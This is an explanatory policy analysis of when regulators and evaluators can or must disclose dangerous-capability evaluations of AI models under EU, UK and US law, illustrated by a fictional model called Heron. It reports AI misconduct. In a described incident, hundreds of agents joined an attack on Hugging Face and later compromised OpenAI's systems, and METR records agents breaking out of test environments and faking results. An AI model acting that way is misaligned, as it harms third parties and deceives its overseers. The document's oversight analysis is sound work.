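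The public gets considerably less. Developers publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer first judges what is necessary, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Signing the code is also optional, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

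The EU AI Act's *Article 78*, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the European Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, and in particular to protect trade secrets and source code. *Recital 167*, which explains the rule's purpose, adds public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information to the list, which doesn't include the public's interest in learning about a danger.

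Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Among other things, that article protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This could help someone who ends up in court for disclosing a trade secret, but it doesn't entitle anyone to ask for a model report.

Someone seeking test results on an AI model could request them under the EU's general law on access to documents. The emissions rule would not help, so the requester would have to show an overriding public interest in disclosure, probably without having read the results. Even showing that would not defeat a refusal on grounds of public security.

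Some critics think Article 78 gives companies too much protection, even against regulators. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the text looks balanced but favours proprietary claims in practice, and proposed giving regulators confidential but enforceable access. That would especially help authorities that have to argue with a company over each document, but it would not by itself make more information public.

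### UK AISI

UK AISI has no power to demand access to models and no duty to publish its findings. Developers agree to give it access, often before release, and it tells them about problems privately so they can fix them. Private reporting is sensible for a newly discovered weakness in a model's safeguards. But UK AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model, which gives it a reason not to publish findings the developer would strongly dislike.

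In February 2024, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop people manipulating the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. That May it reported that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five models it covered, but it referred to the models by colour and did not say who had developed them. By the end of the year it was naming models, as in its joint report with its American counterpart on OpenAI's o1.

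Anonymous results can help researchers and legislators by showing how common a weakness is, but they tell a hospital or bank very little about which model to choose. Naming a model would rarely help an attacker much, since anyone can try simple tricks on all five. The colour code names therefore mainly protected the companies' reputations and their willingness to take part.

Britain has one advantage over the American states because UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers everything the department holds. Anyone can request an unpublished evaluation, and the department would have to weigh the public interest before refusing on commercial or national security grounds.

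Two absolute exemptions could still block the request. One covers information from or about the intelligence agencies, which probably includes UK AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The other covers information that someone outside the department supplied in confidence. It applies only if a court would act on the breach of confidence, and courts accept that a strong enough public interest can excuse such a breach. It is harder to argue that the developer supplied the department's own conclusions about a model.

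### System cards and risk reports

Most of what the public knows about dangerous capabilities comes from system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models. In a typical card, the developer describes tests of whether the model could help with weapons or hacking and whether humans could lose control of it. The developer gives scores for at least some of these tests and states whether it thinks the model has crossed a danger threshold. Developers usually leave out the test questions, the most harmful answers and the details of training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety.

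These omissions have very different justifications. Publishing a model's correct answers about a pathogen could help someone make a weapon, while publishing the computing power could help a competitor but not a weapon maker. The state laws' requirement to describe each redaction is useful because a reader who sees only that the developer has left something out can't tell which reason applies.

Voluntary reports also come late when a company is in a hurry. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. A system card counts as the report, so the law has made an existing industry practice mandatory. It encourages developers to publish more than the minimum but doesn't require it.

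Some developers also write risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models as a whole is acceptably low. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the work people gave them, together with a review by METR. Such a review is more valuable than a score in a system card because someone outside the company has examined the argument, but its value to the public depends on what the reviewer is free to publish.

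### What outside evaluators may publish

No law in the table gives an outside evaluator a right to publish. Whether one can publish depends on its agreement with the developer, and the terms can differ a lot even for the same evaluator. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could choose which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report.

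OpenAI kept more control over the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.

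The published report gives a great deal of detail about the agents and much less about the company:

| Subject | What the report states | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Some quantities, which OpenAI redacted as intellectual property |
| The agents' reasoning | Up to 30 word-for-word excerpts, plus paraphrases | The rest of the more than 100 excerpts in METR's private report |
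| Period | Mainly 7 to 13 July | Earlier incidents during training, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI's conduct | The access and data it gave the investigators | How it ran its own investigation, and what it planned to fix |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | A small part of the activity, which the data did not capture |

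The investigation's scope mattered more than the redactions because it excluded the earlier incidents and the planned repairs, which someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next test would particularly want to know about. OpenAI set the investigation's dates. It published its own account the same day, but METR hadn't seen it and didn't check its claims. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

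METR did get one valuable protection, a statement on the report's first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This lets readers learn whether the redactions matter from someone who has seen the redacted text. The FAA and the NRC could have offered the public a similar assurance, at very little risk, by using an independent reader. The statement's reliability depends on the evaluator's independence, however, and METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its conclusions.

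Whether this was a good arrangement depends on the alternative. No American law entitled the investigators to any of this access, but OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if necessary once an incident is serious enough.

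The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, lets airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but it writes the analysis and decides what to publish. METR has since moved some way towards this approach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data. That access would let investigators see more than OpenAI's terms did, but a company could still remove the most important finding before anyone else reads it unless the rules also settle who controls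 the final text.

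## How would hazard-disclosure rules apply to a dangerous-capability evaluation?

If a US government office found that an unreleased AI model was dangerous and poorly protected, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would probably let it withhold most of its report until the model's launch. A public-interest override, which makes officials weigh secrecy against the public's need to know, would probably require the office to release the verdict, the overall scores and the fact that staff disagreed. The office could still withhold the test questions and the working details of any attack. Comparing the model to a dam or reactor helps in deciding which parts to publish, but helps much less in deciding when to publish them, because AI models change within weeks and competitors can match them within months.

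### An invented report on a model called Heron

Suppose a civilian testing office in the US government has examined Heron, a fictional model that its developer plans to launch in 60 days. A statute required the developer to submit it. The office's report has nine parts:

- The verdict: Heron crosses the office's danger threshold for cyberattacks, and its safeguards are weak.
- The scores: with its safeguards off, Heron completed 19 of 40 practice intrusions. The best model already on sale completed 7.
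- The test method: the office ran each exercise five times on closed practice networks and gave the same exercises to human professionals.
- The test items: the 40 exercises themselves, some of which use real software flaws that nobody has repaired.
- How the testers drew out the capability: the tools and instructions they gave Heron to get its best performance.
- The safeguard weaknesses: with the safeguards on, testers still got harmful help in 31 of 50 attempts. The transcripts show how.
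- Company data: Heron's size, its training data and its first customers.
- Staff dissent: two of the seven testers think the exercises were too easy to support the verdict.
- The repair timetable: the developer has promised stronger safeguards before the launch.

### Heron under FOIA

A journalist requests the report the next day. Whether the office must release it depends largely on whether an official has classified it. Executive Order 14409 already classifies the government's cyber benchmark and threshold, so Exemption 1 would cover both if the office used them. The verdict that Heron crossed the threshold is harder to classify, because releasing it wouldn't reveal where the threshold is. An official could still argue that announcing the verdict would encourage foreign spies to steal the model. Judges usually defer to such predictions, but they expect more than stock phrases. In a case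 about intelligence agencies buying Americans' private data, a federal judge rejected some claims under Exemptions 1 and 3 that relied on boilerplate, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

If nobody classified the report, the office would have trouble protecting the exercises, which most need protection. FOIA has no exemption for dangerous test questions. Exemption 4 would help if a contractor had supplied them in confidence. Two other exemptions require a law enforcement purpose: 7(F), which covers danger to life, and 7(E), which covers investigative techniques whose disclosure could help people evade the law. The IRS recently relied on 7(E) to withhold much of the "data cards" for its AI models, and in October 2026 a judge ruled partly for it and partly against it, according to the Department of Justice's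 *Court Decisions Overview*. Because the IRS enforces tax law, it could show a law enforcement purpose more easily than an office that only runs tests.

Officials might therefore classify the exercises simply because they had no better way to protect them. If they classified the rest of the report too, they could keep its findings from many of the cybersecurity professionals who would have to defend against Heron. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that many of these professionals at companies running critical infrastructure won't know the results of a classified benchmark.

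The company data fall under Exemption 4. The transcripts probably do too, even though the office's own staff produced them, because they would reveal how the developer's safeguards work. It is less clear whether the scores are exempt. The developer could argue that they reveal the performance of an unreleased product, which companies normally keep private. That argument gets much weaker after the launch, when any customer can measure the product's performance.

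Exemption 5 covers the dissent and may also cover the verdict until a senior official adopts it. The developer's repair plan is commercial information, but if the office had set the deadline itself, the deadline would be a government decision and much harder to withhold.

The office must also release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked agencies to describe how much of each record was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. A report with transcript excerpts on every page would be slow to redact and easy to withhold entirely. The office could avoid this by putting the exercises and transcripts in annexes and writing a releasable main text.

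### Heron under a public-interest override

Britain's test suits this case because it favours release when the decision is close. Hospitals, banks and water companies will face attackers who use Heron or something like it. The verdict contains no instructions, and releasing it would give these organisations up to 60 days to install overdue updates and check their backups, which is a substantial benefit.

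The dissent is also valuable, because a bank deciding how much to spend on defence should know if two of the seven testers doubt the verdict. The office could publish the doubt without naming the testers, which would protect them from most of the pressure that makes staff less frank.

The evaluation's exercises would stay secret because the public would gain little from reading them. British law would protect them better than the US Freedom of Information Act, because the British exemption for danger to health or safety is not limited to law enforcement records.

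| Part | FOIA, before the launch | British-style override | Do the answers differ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Probably withheld as classified, commercial or not yet final | Released, perhaps after a short delay | Yes |
| Scores | Withheld if classified, otherwise uncertain | Overall scores released | Probably |
| Test method | Outline released unless classified | Outline released | Only if classified |
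| Test items | Withheld if classified, otherwise hard to protect | Withheld | Yes, if unclassified |
| How testers drew out the capability | Withheld if classified, otherwise hard to protect | Withheld | Yes, if unclassified |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Withheld | Failure rate released, transcripts withheld | Yes, for the failure rate |
| Company data | Withheld | Withheld, unless a fact bears directly on the danger | Rarely |
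| Staff dissent | Withheld | Substance released without names | Yes |
| Repair timetable | Withheld if it is the developer's own plan | Deadline released | Yes |

The override column applies only if no intelligence agency supplied the material. If one did, Britain's absolute exemption would apply, and nobody would weigh the public interest in disclosure. This matters for the American review because the National Security Agency helps to run it.

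A biological version of Heron would change a few rows. Once software companies fix the flaws behind a cyber exercise, its details are much less dangerous. Nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen in the same way, so the office might have to withhold biological test items indefinitely. It could still publish the verdict, as long as it didn't name the pathogen or the step where the model helped most.

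### If the company volunteered the model

If no statute required the developer to submit Heron, the company's data would be about as well protected from disclosure as before, because since 2019 Exemption 4 has covered private business information whether or not the government demanded it. The office's own material would be less protected, because without a rule to enforce, the office could hardly claim that it had compiled the exercises for law enforcement.

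According to NIST, CAISI gets early access to models through agreements with developers. A developer may decide not to sign one if it expects the government to announce "weak safeguards" two months before a launch. An evaluation that only officials read is still better than none, so the risk of losing access is a serious argument for some confidentiality.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute had found. This is some evidence that companies will tolerate publicity about their weaknesses. But the companies wrote those cards, so it doesn't show that they would accept a government report they couldn't edit.

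Secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that firms left out of the August briefing might not volunteer for the review because they didn't know enough about it. Developers plausibly want their results kept private but the rules made public, and the White House has kept the rules private too.

The best solution is probably for the office and the developer to agree, before testing begins, on what the office will publish. The office could promise to keep company data and transcripts private, but not the verdict. Some developers would refuse, but the June order against Anthropic probably made refusal look risky enough to give officials some room to insist on publication.

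### How a model differs from a dam

With both Heron and the flood wall at Oconee, a few experts know about the danger, the owner can reduce it, and the people at risk can't see the evidence. The conclusion is also much less useful to an attacker than the drawings or transcripts. The differences between the two cases mostly affect how strictly and for how long the office should withhold the details.

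One reason to guard the transcripts more strictly than the NRC guarded its flood records is that Heron can be copied. A drawing of the Jocassee Dam helps someone attack only that dam, but a reliable way around Heron's safeguards would work on every copy, and thousands of people could use it at once.

The danger from Heron also has no single location. The people below Jocassee live in one valley, so officials could have warned them through local meetings or a reading room. An attack that used Heron could harm anyone who depends on a computer network. Officials can't warn all of those people privately, which is a good reason to publish the verdict.

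Models also change within weeks. A dam's construction details stay useful to an attacker for decades, but the developer might replace Heron's safeguards before the twenty-business-day deadline for answering a FOIA request. This supports short periods of secrecy, and also quick publication, because a verdict on a version that nobody uses any more is little help. Any published verdict should give the version and the date of the test.

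The last difference is whether anyone can recall the model. While Heron runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. Outsiders then have their last chance to object before release, which is a strong reason to disclose early. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) also calls public reporting of test results especially critical for open-weight models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that the government might extend its review to these models.

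There is less reason to withhold findings about a model's weak safeguards after the model has been openly released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, warned that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

Comparing the risk of an accident with the added risk of attack, as was done for the dam, is also harder for Heron. Engineers had records of past dam failures, but there are no comparable records of serious misuse of AI models, so both sides of the comparison are guesses. Officials can also publish the odds of a dam accident without helping an attacker, whereas the main danger with Heron is that someone will use it to attack, and that person can read the warning.

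### How long a secret would last

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives a rough idea of how long secrecy about a capability is useful. The developer released GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier in February, and its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. The lag behind the most capable American models was longer, and one comparison can't establish a trend.

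Still, if a free model matched Heron four to six months after its launch, withholding the verdict for a year would protect almost nothing. By then anyone could download a model with the same capability, and the hospitals and banks would have lost months of warning. Findings about a capability should therefore stay secret for only weeks or a few months, though the exercises can stay secret for as long as the office uses them.

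The same report shows that a government can publish a detailed evaluation without giving away its tests. CAISI published verdicts, scores with margins of error, and descriptions of its methods. It disclosed that its private test of cyber safeguards had 30 requests and listed their general subjects. For its private biology test, CAISI said only that the test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail. This difference is sensible because the biology questions are probably more dangerous to reveal.

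CAISI also published scores for American models, although not from the classified benchmark. On ExploitBench, a public hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 41 per cent, Opus 4.8 38 per cent and GLM-5.2 21 per cent. The three American models had their system-level safeguards switched off for this test. After releasing these figures, the government would find it difficult to argue that publishing any score for an American model's hacking ability endangers the country. It could argue this more easily for an unreleased model.

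### Proposals for partial disclosure

Several recent proposals would publish an evaluation's overall result and withhold the material behind it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry consortium's test of how well AI systems' safeguards resist attack, publishes an overall grade for each system but pools the results for each type of hazard and attack across all systems. Readers can see which systems are weak overall and which attacks tend to work, but not which attack a particular system handles worst.

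The MLCommons consortium treats every publication as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. That rule is good for transcripts but would be too cautious for verdicts unless officials also considered the worst realistic harm from withholding them. MLCommons seems to recognise this. Child-safety experts advised it that results for individual systems would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so it expects to publish those results in future, with margins of error.

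Two critics of the White House's framework also distinguish between secret tests and public rules. Mitchell quoted one of them, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The other, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, makes the distinction in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. Londoño would publish the criteria, which might include the threshold that the order classifies.

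Another approach is to fix the period of secrecy in advance. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which covers what government testing institutes should tell their foreign counterparts, suggests sharing pre-release results only after the model's release and treats detailed test methods as a grey area. Waiting for release is less likely to upset developers. But if the public also had to wait, outsiders could not object to Heron's launch beforehand.

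Software security has a better model. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days end. For Heron, the office could likewise announce the verdict and the repair deadline early, then publish a description of the weaknesses after the developer has repaired them. A fixed date also stops a developer from prolonging the secrecy by missing its deadline, which is roughly what happened at Oconee.

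*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee that would decide what to withhold and complete a five-part form for each restriction. The members would state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk, what level of disclosure they chose, and when they will review the decision. They could not approve a restriction until the form was complete. A public log would list the categories of material withheld, the review date and the names of the members who signed. People could contest the restriction, its continuation past the review date or the committee's independence.

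This proposal is for research, but it would suit government evaluations well because it sets a date for reconsidering a refusal, which a Vaughn index doesn't do. Its weak point is the committee's membership, because the form would be little more than a formality if the developer or the testing office chose all the members.

### Independent readers

Some information is useful only to specialists, so a few proposals would give different readers different levels of detail. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general conclusions widely and reserving detailed attack scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested basing each reader's access on security clearance or legal mandate. They also wanted liability protection for those who disclose risks, because otherwise a company may suppress information that a court could use against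 it. That protection should not cover failing to fix the problem.

Independent reviewers need some of the company data too. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), internal information can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a dangerous question because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed to refuse. The paper acknowledges that sharing it increases the risk of leaks. This supports giving Heron's company data to a few reviewers under strict conditions, since the public has much less use for it.

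The most detailed plan is for reviewers who work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares these reviewers with the inspectors the NRC stations at nuclear plants. It describes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence. It recommends detailed reports at least every three months.

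Under their plan, the developer could correct factual errors and redact a narrow range of sensitive material, but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had happened. A government report should not have such a clause because, although it might persuade a reluctant company to take part, it would let the company hide the kind of result that the office got for Heron.

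For biological and chemical tests, the most useful proposal is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies and research. Its 28 criteria require a developer to state, among other things, how many questions it used, which safeguards were on, how it got the best performance from the model, and what score would indicate a dangerous capability. The developer must also give at least one sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. Readers can then judge roughly how hard the test was without learning anything about a weapon.

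If a required detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement about it. METR gave readers a similar assurance about OpenAI's redactions.

STREAM also asks developers to describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. Under Exemption 5, a US agency could withhold the same kind of disagreement among its staff. The two testers' doubts about Heron's verdict might therefore get more publicity if the testers worked for a developer that followed STREAM than if they worked for the government.

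### Could a verdict help attackers?

Attackers can learn something even from a bare verdict. Criminals who learn that Heron is unusually good at hacking, and badly protected, know which model to try on launch day. A foreign government may decide the model is worth stealing. Rival developers learn that the capability is achievable, which might encourage them to pursue it.

The risk of theft is a good reason to briefly delay publishing the verdict while the developer secures its computers. The argument about rivals is weaker, because they will learn what Heron can do when the developer advertises it in 60 days, and they may catch up within months anyway. The best way to deal with the criminals is to repair the safeguards before the launch, and a public verdict makes it harder for the developer to launch without that repair. Publishing the verdict with no repair planned would be much riskier.

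The office could also publish its two findings at different times. It might immediately announce that Heron crosses the cyber threshold, which is the main thing defenders need to know to prepare. It could then report the weak safeguards when they are repaired or when Heron launches, whichever comes first.

### Tests that models have already seen

Developers can train a model on published test questions, either deliberately or by collecting them along with other data from the internet. The model's score then partly reflects memorisation. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this problem but don't prove it. The model scored 75 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, about 6 points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 42 per cent, about 36 points behind. The tests measure different skills, so GLM-5.2 may simply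 be worse at the ones PortBench measures. But its developer had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

For Heron, this strongly supports withholding the exercises but gives no reason to withhold the scores. The office can keep a test private and still name it, describe what it measures and publish a redacted sample.

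The instructions and tools that testers use to draw out a capability need separate treatment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. But readers need to know how hard the testers tried, because a low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The office could publish the number of attempts, how long the testers worked, and the general types of tools they used.

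### False reassurance

A short summary can also make people feel safer than they should. Charnock and colleagues warn that people may treat a bare statement that a review occurred as evidence that the developer's practices are adequate. Even a summary of findings can mislead. For example, an evaluator might face pressure to omit a near miss that revealed a serious weakness, on the grounds that nobody was hurt.

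A reassuring verdict needs more evidence than an alarming one. If Heron completed 19 intrusions, it can do at least that much, whatever the testers overlooked. If it had completed none, the cause could have been a lack of ability, poor instructions or too few attempts. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability. The office could therefore publish a warning with few details, but should publish a reassuring result only with a good account of what it tested, what access it had and what it left out.

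Following a reporting standard doesn't solve this. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer could meet STREAM's criteria with badly flawed tests, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

With Heron, the risk of false reassurance is greatest after the 60 days, when the developer announces that it has strengthened the safeguards. The office should test the new version before repeating that claim, and publish the new failure rate beside the old rate of 31 out of 50. If the office has no time to repeat the test, it should say so when it repeats the claim.
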